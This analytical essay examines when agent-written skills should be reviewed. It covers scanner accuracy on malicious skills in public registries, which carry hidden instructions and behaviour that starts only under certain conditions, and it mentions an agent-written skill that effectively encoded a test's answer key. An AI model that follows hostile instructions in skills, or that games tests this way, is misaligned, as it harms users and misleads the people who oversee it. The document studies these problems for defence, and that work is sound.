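Undo works best on a bad change to a good skill. Suppose the Dublin manager is away for a week and lets the accountant approve invoices up to 8,000. The agent mistakes this for a permanent rule and patches the skill. The next month, the accountant sees an invoice for 6,900 in the ready list, restores the earlier version and moves the invoice back to the manager's list. The accountant knew the right answer, had permission to fix the skill and caught the invoice before anyone paid it. Reviewing the patch would have prevented the error, but someone would have had to review every other patch too.

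The original fault in the invoice skill is different because it was there from the beginning. When the skill reaches London, there is no earlier version with the right limit to restore, so somebody has to understand the fault and then either correct the text or withdraw the skill. The London colleague wouldn't get a "Learned" notice, because their agent has only loaded a copy.

Some bad skills do too little damage for anyone to notice. The agent-written skills in SkillsBench caused about one more failure in every ten tasks, which an owner could easily blame on harder tasks. OpenClaw's learned skills come from finished work and may well be better. But the case for applying skills at once assumes that a typical new skill is at least harmless, and OpenClaw's documentation has no figures to support that assumption.

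For errors that people can see, a simple calculation shows how much reach matters. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody notices any one error as it happens, $r$ the number of errors per week among all users, and $d$ the number of weeks between the first notice and the undo. If each error has the same independent chance of being the one that somebody notices, the expected total is

$$E=\frac{1}{q}+rd$$

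The first term is the average number of errors up to and including the one that somebody notices. The second is the number that occur after that, before someone fixes the skill.

Suppose the London office processes 100 invoices a week and, as before, one in a hundred wrongly skips the manager, so $r$ is 1. If people notice one error in ten and take a week to act, the expected total is 11 errors. If ten offices of the same size use the skill and have the same problem, they make ten errors a week and notice the fault after about one week instead of ten. The expected total is then 20 errors, less than double the total for one office.

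This argument for instant use is stronger than is usually acknowledged, but it depends on two conditions that are hard to maintain as a skill spreads. First, employees must remain as likely to notice an error. If they assume that anything in the company library must be right and notice only one error in fifty, the ten offices will make 60 errors before the undo. Second, the undo must reach every office. If each office has its own copy and nobody tells the others about the fault, each must discover it separately, and the total rises to 110 even at the original rate of noticing.

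If the skill reaches the whole company, people in purchasing and audit may not know that a manager was supposed to see the larger invoices, so they might almost never notice. Tokyo is the exception. People there would complain on the first morning, so a quick undo is probably enough protection for that office.

### What an undo leaves in place

Restoring a skill changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't return the eleven London invoices to the manager. OpenClaw's Workshop shows how often an agent has used a skill and when it last did, but to find the affected invoices, someone would have to search the accounting system for every invoice between £4,350 and £5,000 since the skill arrived. An agent can also go on using the old text briefly after the undo, because a worker keeps the copy OpenClaw gave it until the end of the turn.

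The damage in London may still be small. Most of the eleven invoices were probably genuine, and the manager would have approved them. If the manager would have refused one in twenty, the expected number of bad payments is about 0.6. A company could reasonably accept that to get a useful skill several weeks earlier. Its auditors might still object that eleven payments were made without the required approval, even if none of them was wrong.

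Mistakes in other work are harder to correct. An agent that follows a faulty skill can send a customer the wrong price or delete files that have no backup, and a single error may outweigh a year of convenience. The calculation above gives every error the same weight, so it is a poor guide for such skills.

Supporters of instant use can answer that actions should need approval, not skills. Under Metere's scheme, an agent using an unverified skill can do anything reversible but has to ask before it makes a payment. In Dublin and London, the agent only marks invoices as ready and a person releases the money, so there is usually time to correct a mistake once someone notices it. The finance director's agent can mark an invoice and pay it within the same minute, so the company would have to require approval of each payment or have someone who knows the limits read the skill before the agent loads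 it.

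## Which defects gates have been shown to catch

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the wrong limit, and nobody knows how often reviewers do. Researchers have run scanners on thousands of malicious skills and tested many procedures on realistic tasks, but they have hardly studied the people who approve skills.

The table covers seven kinds of defect and four ways of finding them. Supervised use means people check an agent's results while a skill is on probation. "Measured" means someone has tried the check on skills and recorded the results, which may be poor. "Argued" means there are good reasons to expect a result but no figures, and "unknown" means there is neither.

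| Defect | Scan | Test | Human review | Supervised use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed file | Measured: catches most | Argued: catches it if someone checks that the skill loaded | Argued: often misses it | Argued: often misses it |
| Leaked secret or one client's data | Argued: finds passwords more easily than client details | Argued: misses it | Argued: catches what the reader recognizes | Unknown |
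| Malicious instructions | Measured: catches anything from almost none to almost all | Measured: catches most | Unknown for ordinary reviewers | Argued: catches only visible harm |
| Description that fires at the wrong time | Argued: misses it | Measured: catches it | Measured indirectly: readers are lenient | Argued: catches some cases |
| Procedure that fits only its first case | Argued: can flag suspicious figures | Measured: catches it only with new cases | Argued: catches it if the reader knows the work | Argued: catches it if users' work differs |
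| Plausible but wrong procedure | Measured indirectly: text quality predicts usefulness | Measured: catches it if the right answer is known | Unknown | Argued: catches errors that users can see |
| Duplicate of, or conflict with, another skill | Argued: finds close matches | Measured: catches it if the other skills are installed | Argued: catches it if the reader knows the library | Unknown |

Supervised use has no measured cells because nobody has measured how often users notice a skill's errors.

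### A missing pair of quotation marks

Suppose the accountant rewords the invoice skill's description to begin "Supplier invoices: matches them to purchase orders." In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, this edit would make the skill disappear. The header of a SKILL.md file is written in a format called YAML, where a colon followed by a space has a special meaning unless the whole description is in quotation marks. A reviewer would probably think the edit was an improvement.

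Gomez (2026) explains in *Copilot Studio* that Copilot Studio skips a skill with an invalid header and loads the rest of the agent without warning. If the skipped skill contained the approval limit for invoices, the agent could still match invoices but would no longer have the limit. Microsoft's documentation lists eight reasons for skipping a skill, including a missing description, a description that is too long and a name that another skill already uses.

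Software can check for six of the eight before anyone uploads the file. Gomez wrote a short program to do this and ran it on ten skills, each with one planted defect. It reported eight failures and four warnings. One warning was for a description with a # sign after a space. YAML treats the rest of such a line as a comment, so the skill loads with only half its description. A check that the file is valid would miss this, and so would a reader who didn't know the rule.

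These faults have mattered more since October 2026, when Microsoft's documentation added a preview of a marketplace for sharing skills within an organization. Two teams may independently call a skill "invoice-check". The documentation doesn't cover what the marketplace does in that case, but an agent that has two skills with the same name skips one of them. Gomez suggests that teams add their own prefix to skill names before they start sharing.

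### Secrets and client details

Passwords and access keys often have a recognizable form, so a scan should find many of them. None of the scanner studies discussed here gives a separate figure for how many passwords and keys scanners miss in skills. False alarms are easier to document. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a scanner from Cisco mistook example commands in instructions, and dummy keys in test files, for leaked credentials.

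A client's data can look like ordinary business text. If the accountant's agent had added "accept a 3% price difference from Harrow Print", everyone who loads the skill could see what the company had agreed with one supplier. A scan for personal data might not flag a company name and a percentage, and a test would pass because the instruction is correct. The manager in accounts payable might recognize the term as confidential, but a reviewer from IT probably would not.

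### Malicious skills

Liu and colleagues also counted the malicious skills among 98,380 collected from two public registries in January 2026. Pattern matching and a language model that read the instructions flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment that contained fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undisclosed address. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or one in every 627 collected. The registries later removed all 157.

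A single publisher produced 54% of the malicious skills. Most of the harmful content was in plain language, and 84% of the 632 problems were in SKILL.md files, so a scanner that read only the scripts would have missed most of it. Almost three quarters of the malicious skills did things that nobody could have inferred from their descriptions.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the flagged skills they hadn't confirmed and judged that 93% contained harmful behavior that starts only under certain conditions. If the same share of all 4,130 unconfirmed skills were harmful, about 4% of the collection would be malicious. But they also found that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously without being confirmed were harmless tools, which is hard to reconcile with such a high rate. *MalSkills* (2026) supports a rate closer to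 that of the 157 confirmed skills. Its scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 public skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of these, or 0.27% of the total. Of the 400, 262 came from three registries that already ran security checks.

Security weaknesses are much more common than malice. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an analysis of 31,132 public skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. That figure includes honest mistakes, such as a script with access to more files than it needs.

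### How accurate scanners are

To test a scanner, researchers need skills known to be malicious or harmless. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills. The researchers generated most of these with a language model and confirmed the attacks by running them in a sandbox, and they collected another 703 published by attackers. For comparison, they used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

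They then tried 12 scanner configurations. The best, a scanner from Sentry that combines fixed rules with a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones. A scanner from the security company Snyk flagged only 82 harmless skills but missed 71% of the malicious ones. Scanners that read the instructions with a language model generally caught more malicious skills, but they often flagged skills that had good reasons to install software or request access.

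A scanner can have a high detection rate because it recognizes the most common attack. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 published skills but only 21.6% of the full set. Most of the published skills delivered known kinds of malware, and two accounts had produced 81% of them. Some scanners were particularly poor at detecting instructions that make an agent put biased or false content in its answers. Cisco's scanner caught 32% of these, even when it used a language model.

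The same scanner can perform very differently from study to study. Cisco's scanner caught 92.7% of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different configuration of the scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills. A company should therefore test a scanner on its own skills rather than rely on one published figure.

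Newer scanners perform better, according to their developers. The one in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) caught 91.0% of malicious skills in a sample from Guo and colleagues' collection and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports catching 95.6% of malicious skills and flagging 3.3% of harmless ones, although false alarms rose to 22.6% at a setting that caught 99% of malicious skills. When *MaliciousSkillBench* tested detectors on skills from unfamiliar sources, none combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

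Running a skill can help distinguish a dangerous one from a harmless one that needs powerful access. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a system that runs each skill in a simulated environment and checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is turned off, and whether the advertised task requires that effect. The system caught 96.1% of harmful skills and flagged 4.2% of harmless ones, while scanners that used a model or an agent to judge the files flagged 43 to 54% of the harmless ones.

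Someone who knows how a scanner works can also design a malicious skill to get past it.

A company that uses several scanners has to decide what to do when their results differ. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Blocking every flagged skill would remove more than a third of the listings, while blocking only those flagged by all three would let almost all of the flagged skills through. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) attributes the disagreements largely to differences in what each scanner inspects, and recommends that people decide the disputed cases.

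Scanners can raise many false alarms on a curated library too. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, on which a scanner reported 988 findings. The maintainers identified one systematic mistake: the scanner flagged a skill as stealing data when it read its own access key and called its own service. They also found and fixed a real problem, so they couldn't simply ignore the reports.

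### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good scanner will be wrong in most of its alarms if malicious skills are rare. Let $b$ be the share of skills that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the scanner catches, and $f$ the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and flags 5% of harmless ones. Among the 98,380 public skills, it would catch 141 of the 157 malicious ones but also flag about 4,911 of the other 98,223. Only about 2.8% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

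The same calculation works with measured rates. In the last column of this table, malicious skills are assumed to be as common as in Liu and colleagues' count.

| Scanner | Source of the rates | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Assumed | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| Sentry, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
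| Cisco, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| Snyk | Guo and colleagues | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |
| New file scanner | *Scan Before You Install* | 91.0% | 1.2% | 11% |
| System that runs the skill | *SkillSentry* | 96.1% | 4.2% | 4% |

VirusTotal's last figure is probably too favorable. The harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal, so the test may have been missing skills that VirusTotal tends to flag by mistake. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, calculating that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Cisco's rule-based scanner would be correct, even if it caught every malicious skill.

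A scan can still be useful. In the assumed example, it lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from one in 627 to about one in 5,900 for skills that pass. A company could also run only the flagged skills through a second check. If that check had *SkillSentry*'s rates and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, it would flag about 136 malicious and 204 harmless skills, so 40% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower because both checks could wrongly flag a harmless skill with unusual access.

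At the public registry's rate, a company with 300 skills would expect 0.5 malicious ones and, with the assumed scanner, 15 false alarms. Liu and colleagues caution that an internal library may differ from a public registry. Employees are presumably less likely than strangers to publish malware, but an agent can save hostile instructions it found on a web page. Internal skills also often use systems that outsiders can't reach, which may cause more false alarms.

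### Descriptions in a growing library

A scan can't show whether an agent will load a skill at the right time. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), which examined 145 skills, points out that only running an agent shows whether it finds the skill, uses it correctly or gets confused by another one. A skill description that works today may also stop working as colleagues add more skills.

*Skill-Use* (2026) tested whether agents find the right skill for a task when it is installed alone or among 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. Agents mostly found it when it was alone. Performance fell mainly between one and ten skills and changed little after that. Most failures happened because the agent opened no skill at all, which is hard for a user to notice. For example, an agent that misses the invoice skill still produces a list of invoices, but without the approval limit.

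Larger libraries hurt the performance of some models more than others. *SkillCoach* (2026) had models choose skills from libraries of increasing size and scored them on both missed skills and wrong choices. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell clearly once the library contained about 26 irrelevant skills, while another model kept its accuracy until about 194. The test covered only the choice of skills, which may be why the problem appeared later than in *Skill-Use*.

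Adding similar skills makes a model more likely to choose the wrong one than adding unrelated skills does. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a model chose correctly every time from 20 skills that had no close competitors. Adding one competitor for each skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%. A second invoice skill could therefore cause more errors than ten skills on unrelated subjects.

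An audit department's skill that "checks supplier invoices for missing tax numbers" could pass all its own tests and still sometimes load in place of the accountant's skill. Anthropic's advice to test a new skill alongside the existing ones addresses this problem.

In a library of 200 skills, each with 20 test requests run three times, repeating every older skill's tests with the new one installed would take 12,000 runs per promotion. Testing only the five skills most similar to the new one would take 300. Claude's duplicate notices could help to choose those five, although Anthropic gives no figures for how many conflicts the notices find.

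Better organization may also help. O'Reilly describes research in which agents searched a hierarchy of subjects instead of one long list, and the hierarchy's advantage grew with the size of the library. A company could also keep a large library but give each agent only a few of its skills. The software company Atlassian recommends fewer than five for each of its Rovo agents.

### Procedures that are wrong or fit only one case

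*SkillsBench* provides the best evidence that tests can expose a bad procedure. Its current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, such as finance and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of the result. An agent attempts each task three times without skills and three times with skills curated by people. The task instructions don't mention the skills, so the agent has to find them itself.

Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Stronger models can also benefit, though not always by much. GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rates, gained 15.8 or 19.7 points depending on the agent program, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4.

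On an earlier version of the benchmark, with 84 tasks, curated skills produced a similar gain and model-written skills produced no consistent gain. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks, instructions and skills have changed between versions, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. The lower pass rates with model-written skills in the current version therefore don't show that newer models write worse skills. O'Reilly reports that an engineer who repeated the comparison with skills from real debugging sessions got much better results.

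*SkillsBench* examined twelve of the runs with model-written skills to find out what had gone wrong. In one task, an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model-written skill gave the units as millimeters, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was correct. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption.

The test caught the error, but ten days after the runs somebody changed the test to also accept the answer in millimeters, so this is not a clear example of a caught defect. A company that uses tests as a gate has to check the tests too, because an incorrect one can reject a reasonable skill.

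In another case, a skill that fit only one task passed its test. The agent had written the skill in the same environment where it would later be tested. The skill named the exact parts of the web app that needed fixing and the items the test would check, so it was in effect an answer key. It passed every time, while the general advice in the curated skill never led to a pass. A gate that tested only on that task would have ranked the agent's skill above the curated one.

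*SkillsBench* screens its curated skills for such shortcuts with an automatic check for task-specific file names, numbers and expected outputs. A similar check might flag the 5,000 in the invoice skill, but a person would still have to determine whose limit it was.

SWE-Skills-Bench is closer to the invoice problem because it tests general skills in particular software projects. It uses 49 public skills and about 565 tasks from real code repositories, according to *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026). Templates for GitHub did harm in this benchmark, and *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that the gains were limited.

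### What human reviewers catch

No study found on this subject measures how many defects human reviewers catch in agent-written skills. The nearest evidence is *SkillCT*, which had three people score 140 skills on nine qualities and compared their scores with an assessment that included running the skills. The scorers tended to accept a description if it gave the general idea of a task, even when it didn't match the instructions in detail, so reviewers may approve descriptions that cause a skill to load at the wrong time.

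The readers were stricter about skills that didn't state their limits, and often marked them down, although agents running them frequently refused unsuitable requests anyway. That strictness could be useful with the invoice skill, whose main fault is a missing limit on where it applies. But the readers in *SkillCT* were scoring skills for a study, and a manager with a queue of requests may read less carefully.

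In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), experts reviewed 75 skills for medical research. They ran each skill on representative tasks, scored it and decided whether it was fit for release. This is much more thorough than reading a file and approving it. Neither study planted known faults in agent-written skills and counted how many the reviewers found.

The reviewers who confirmed malicious skills for Liu and colleagues agreed on 94.5% of their decisions. But they were security researchers with records of what each skill had done when it ran, and most reviewers in a company have neither that training nor those records. One malicious skill they found was a copy of a legitimate skill with only three lines added, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

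Expert review doesn't guarantee that a skill will help, either. Each *SkillsBench* task that passed the automatic checks received at least 30 minutes of human review, yet curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only four fewer passes in 54 attempts, so some of these losses may be due to chance. But in the failures the researchers examined, the skill often prescribed a method that was correct in principle but too complicated for the agent to carry out.

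A company could test its own reviewers with little effort by planting one fault in each of 20 ordinary skills, such as a missing currency or a client's name, and mixing them with unaltered skills in a practice queue. If the reviewers found 12 of the 20 faults, their true detection rate for such faults would probably be between 39% and 78%. That range is wide, but it would give the company some idea of whether its reviewers could catch the fault in the invoice skill.

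## When an approval step costs more than it prevents

A company whose reviewers catch half the faults planted in a practice queue may still have reason not to review every skill its agents write. Each review takes somebody's time, and a good skill helps nobody while it waits. Reviewers also reject some good skills, and people who lose patience with the queue share skills without review. For some skills, these drawbacks are much larger than the harm a review prevents.

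### A simple test

Let $p$ be the share of submitted skills that have a serious fault and $c$ the share of those faults that the reviewer catches. Let $u$ be the number of times people would use a faulty skill before somebody discovered the fault anyway, and $h$ the average harm per use. Averaged over all submissions, one review averts harm of

$$p \times c \times u \times h$$

Now let $r$ be the cost of the reviewer's time, $v$ the daily value of a good skill and $t$ the number of days the decision takes. One review costs

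$$r + (1-p) \times v \times t$$

The second term counts only good skills because the company loses nothing by waiting for a faulty one.

The dollar figures in this example and the ones that follow are illustrative. One skill in ten is faulty, each use of a faulty skill does \$20 of harm, and a review costs \$30 and takes three days.

| Skill | Uses before discovery | Daily value | Faults caught | Harm averted | Cost of review |
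|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 3 | \$1 | 50% | \$3 | \$33 |
| Organization-wide | 600 | \$50 | 50% | \$600 | \$165 |
| Organization-wide, weak reviewer | 600 | \$50 | 5% | \$60 | \$165 |

Reviewing the private skill costs about eleven times as much as it saves. A faster decision wouldn't make the review worthwhile, since the reviewer's time alone costs \$30. Reviewing the organization-wide skill is clearly worthwhile if the reviewer catches half the faults, but loses money if the reviewer catches one in twenty.

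With these figures, a review of the organization-wide skill is worth doing if the reviewer catches at least 14% of faults, so the company needs only a rough estimate of the catch rate. A reviewer who finds 6 of 20 planted faults probably meets that standard.

The length of the wait matters as much as the reviewer's skill. With the better reviewer, the review costs more than it saves if the decision takes longer than about 13 days, and a three-week wait would bring its cost to \$975. With the weak reviewer, the review would save more than it costs if the decision came within 16 hours.

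### When more users weaken the case for review

Wider reach doesn't always strengthen the case for a gate, because $u$ includes only the uses before somebody finds the fault. In the earlier invoice example, one office like London's makes about 11 errors before somebody undoes the skill, and ten such offices make only about 20 in total. But the total loss from a delay is ten times as large for ten offices as for one.

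If the manager would have refused one in twenty of the wrongly passed invoices, each error costs the company about \$300 on average. If the skill is also worth \$10 a day to each office, a review prevents \$165 of harm for one office and costs \$57. For ten offices, it prevents \$300 of harm and costs \$300, so the company gains nothing.

The result changes if people trust the company library and stop checking. If they notice one error in fifty instead of one in ten, the ten offices make 60 errors, and the review prevents \$900 in losses and still costs \$300. The best reason to review a widely shared skill may be that its users have stopped looking for mistakes, so a company should ask whether people still check the skill in question.

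### What the test leaves out

The formula assumes that every good skill eventually gets through. Suppose the reviewer rejects one good skill in twenty, and an organization-wide skill would have been worth \$50 a day for 200 working days. Those rejections add an average of \$450 to the cost of each review, bringing it to \$615, slightly more than the \$600 of harm averted. If the reviewer gives a clear reason that lets the author fix the problem and get the skill approved within another five working days, the rejections add only about \$11.

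More seriously, the test omits rare, very large harm. If one submitted skill in ten thousand would cause a loss of \$1 million, and the reviewer would catch half of those too, each review would avert another \$50 on average, enough to justify reviewing the private skill. A company can't estimate a one-in-ten-thousand risk from a few dozen skills, so it should first ask what the worst outcome would be, and use the test only if it could tolerate that outcome.

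Reviews also have benefits that the formula doesn't include. The manager in accounts payable stopped the invoice skill and also got it rewritten so that it worked for other people. Authors may also take more care if they know somebody will read their work, which would lower $p$.

Finally, the delay depends on what else is in the queue. Suppose a reviewer can review ten skills a day. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, a skill spends an average of $1/(10-a)$ days in the system when $a$ skills are submitted per day. The average is half a day with 8 submissions a day, two days with 9.5, and ten days with 9.9. When a reviewer is near capacity, a few private skills that nobody needed to review can therefore make the delay much longer.

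### Twenty changes that nobody saw

A gate can also fail because the reviewer doesn't know there is anything to review. Foma (2026), in *The gate staged the write. The composer hid the command*, describes a user of the desktop app for Hermes, the open-source agent, who turned on its approval setting for skills. About eight days later, the user found twenty skill changes waiting in a folder, though the app had not notified them of any. Several of the changes came from Hermes's background reviews, which look for lessons after a conversation.

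Approval is off by default in Hermes. Nous Research suggests it for secure environments, for small models that misjudge what they have learned, and for people who want to see what the agent is changing. When approval is on, every change to a skill waits in a folder, even one the user asked for in conversation, because a SKILL.md file is too long to review in the chat. The command /skills pending shows the waiting changes.

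In the desktop app, that command only showed a message saying that the sidebar managed skills. The sidebar listed installed skills but not pending changes. Hermes already had a count of pending changes, meant for notification badges, but the desktop app never used it.

Foma, an AI agent that contributes code to the project, traced the fault after the user reported it on GitHub. The user had also reported the fault in the version of Hermes that works through messaging apps, but Foma found that approval worked there, and the user agreed. Foma then proposed a code change that would let the desktop app run the five review commands. The change would not add a badge or a list of waiting changes, so users would still have to remember to check.

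The proposal was still open on August 31, 2026, and later documentation doesn't show whether Nous Research adopted it. As of late October, its *Slash Commands Reference* lists the review commands for the terminal and for messaging apps. As of early December, its *Hermes Desktop* describes a Skills tab with installed skills and a catalog of optional ones, but doesn't mention pending changes. In August, Foma advised reviewing changes from the terminal or turning approval off.

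This is one user's experience, and nobody has reported how many others had the same problem. The direct loss may have been small. If the twenty changes arrived evenly, they waited about four days on average. At \$1 a day for each good change, that comes to \$72. But the user probably believed that the agent was learning from corrections when it was still following its old instructions. The user also wouldn't have noticed that the background changes were missing, because they had never asked for them.

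In this case, one person's agent made twenty changes in eight days, or 2.5 a day. Fifty people with equally active agents would produce 125 changes a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 21 hours a day. Most companies would not pay for that to protect people from their own private skills.

### What DORA found about software changes

The best-known research on the cost of approval concerns software that people wrote. DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, has surveyed software professionals for years about how their organizations build and release software. Many companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team to approve each change before release. DORA compared such companies with others on four measures:

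- lead time, or how long a finished change takes to reach users
- deployment frequency, or how often the team releases changes
- restore time, or how long the team takes to recover from a failure
- change fail rate, or the share of changes that cause a failure

*Accelerate* reports that teams with external approval did worse on lead time, deployment frequency and time to restore service, and that their change fail rate was no better. The book calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all," in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. According to *Chapter 7*, an unsigned set of study notes on the book, teams performed better with peer review or no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not significantly correlated with performance.

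DORA (2019) again advised companies to replace heavyweight external approval with peer review. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on that report and says there was no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. It gives no effect sizes, so a company can't use it to estimate how many days an approval board adds or how many failures the board prevents.

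DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to make fewer, larger releases, and larger releases are riskier. Similarly, an accountant who waits two weeks for each decision on a skill may submit six edits together, which gives the reviewer a longer and more confusing comparison to read. DORA says its data supported its explanation. But if external approval makes releases riskier, teams that use it should have a higher change fail rate, and *Accelerate* found no correlation between the two.

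These correlations could partly reflect the reasons companies adopt approval. DORA warns that organizations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. If companies with the most fragile systems are the most likely to have an approval board, the board could prevent many failures and still leave them with only an average failure rate.

Failures in skills can also be harder to notice than failures in software. A failed software release usually causes a visible error, and the team can often reverse the release quickly. People in London might not notice for months that the invoice skill applies the wrong limit, so the usual measures would count it as a successful change. A check before release is therefore more valuable for the invoice skill than for a typical software change.

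DORA's results are most useful for deciding who should review. DORA objects to approval by people too far from the work to understand a change, such as the IT administrator who found nothing wrong with the line about 5,000. The manager in accounts payable is much closer to a peer reviewer. Peer review can also satisfy rules that require somebody other than the author to approve a change. A company subject to such rules needs an approval step even if that step fails the cost test, but it can choose a colleague who decides the same day instead of a board that meets once a month.

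DORA also found that teams performed better when people clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the company kept a formal process. Explaining the approval process clearly may be the easiest improvement to make. An author who knows who will decide, and by when, has less reason to look for another way to share a skill.

### Reviewers who stop reading

A reviewer with a long queue may start approving skills without reading them. DORA argues that people can't give risky changes enough attention if they must review every change the same way, but it doesn't measure the effect. Metere made a similar argument about approving an agent's actions, and OpenClaw removed some of its approval prompts as redundant. Hermes makes it easy to approve changes unread, because someone with twenty waiting changes sees a one-line summary of each and can approve them all with one command. If a long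 queue lowered the catch rate for organization-wide skills from 50% to 10%, each review would avert only \$120 of harm, and the gate would lose money. A company can check its own records for approvals that came too quickly. A SKILL.md file of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so a reviewer who approves one after twenty seconds hasn't read it. The company could also plant faults at the beginning and end of a long queue and see whether the reviewer finds fewer at the end.

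### Copies that go around the gate

People can often share a skill without going through the approval gate. Claude lets colleagues share skills directly, and in almost any product, people can email the folder or paste the instructions into a new skill. The makers of these products publish no figures on how often this happens, though it is presumably more common when reviews are slow.

A copied skill can do more harm than the same skill in an unreviewed library, because nobody can correct all the copies at once. In the earlier example, ten offices made 20 errors with one shared skill but 110 with separate copies. A gate that catches half of all faulty skills lowers the average number of errors per faulty skill from 20 to 10, provided everyone uses it. If one faulty skill in ten spreads through copies instead, the average is back to 20:

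$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 110 = 20$$

If more than one in ten spreads that way, the company would have fewer errors without a gate. This example is unfavorable to gates because it assumes that a copied skill reaches all ten offices, when most copies probably reach only one or two colleagues. But it shows why a company shouldn't judge a gate only by the skills that go through it. If submissions fall after a review process starts, people may have stopped sharing skills, or they may be sharing them outside the library.

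Banning private sharing doesn't stop people from pasting text, and it makes the copies even harder to find. Approving or rejecting skills quickly is more likely to work. If the London colleague can get an approved version by tomorrow and receive updates to it, they have little reason to ask the accountant for the file.

### Where to put the gate

The most useful change is to review skills only when they are proposed for shared use. Suppose a company's agents write 100 private skills, and five are later shared with the whole organization. If a person reviews all 100 when the agents write them, the reviews cost \$3,270 and avert \$3,300 of harm. Reviewing only those five, at the time of promotion, costs \$825 and still averts \$3,000.

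A review at promotion is probably more accurate as well. In the first month, only the accountant used the invoice skill, so a reviewer who read it then would have had no reason to object to the 5,000.

A private skill can still need a review if its owner's agent can do serious damage, such as the finance director's agent, which can release payments. A skill also needs a review if it belongs to an agent that several people use, because they all share the skill.

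Exempting skills with few permissions shortens the queue further. If a fault in an organization-wide skill that formats meeting notes does \$1 of harm per use, a review averts \$30 of harm, which barely covers the reviewer's time and leaves out the cost of the delay. But permissions don't reliably predict harm. The invoice skill needs only ordinary tools, as does a skill that tells staff how to answer customers' legal questions. A company should exempt skills whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, and review those that affect payments, commitments to customers or regulated work, even if they contain no scripts.

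Software can also check every skill and send only the ones it flags to a person. Hermes handles skills from public registries in roughly this way. It blocks skills that its scanner rates dangerous and lets the user override milder findings after reviewing them. It applies looser rules to skills from a list of trusted sources. DORA likewise recommends identifying high-risk changes early and giving them extra scrutiny.

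The next table compares four arrangements for the organization-wide skill. The third assumes the software flags 60% of faulty skills and 10% of good ones, and the reviewer catches half the faults in the flagged skills. In the fourth, reviewers miss a three-day deadline for 40% of skills, which then go live unread.

| Arrangement | Harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every skill within three days | \$600 | \$165 | \$435 |
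| A person reviews every skill, but takes ten days | \$600 | \$480 | \$120 |
| A person reviews only flagged skills, within three days | \$360 | \$18 | \$342 |
| Skills go live unread if the reviewer misses the deadline | \$360 | \$153 | \$207 |

Reviewing every submission promptly is best if the company has enough reviewers. If it doesn't, flagging is better, because it needs only 15 reviews for every 100 submissions and keeps most of the benefit. But flagging misses faults that the software doesn't recognize, such as the one in the invoice skill. For those, the company would need another rule, such as sending every skill that mentions an approval limit to accounts payable. The company should also send reviewers a random sample of unflagged skills. If they find serious faults in several of them, the flags are missing too much.

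A deadline limits the delay, but the company has to decide what happens when a reviewer misses it. Letting the skill go live is reasonable if it can do little harm, and in the table this does better than a ten-day queue. If each use of a faulty skill did \$200 of harm instead of \$20, the ten-day queue would do better, with a net benefit of \$5,520 compared with \$3,447 for letting skills go live unread. Automatically rejecting skills that weren't reviewed in time is no better, since it punishes authors for the reviewer's absence and encourages them to make copies. If the reviewer misses the deadline for a skill like the invoice one, the request should go to a second person who knows the approval limits, and the author should be told who that is.

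## Updates, suspension and withdrawal after approval

When the manager in accounts payable approves the invoice skill, the approval covers the text the manager read that day. The accountant's agent may edit that text a week later. Even if nobody edits it, a program that the skill's scripts call may change, the company may revise its payment rules, or a new model may replace the one that reads the skill. The library will still list the skill as approved after any of these changes.

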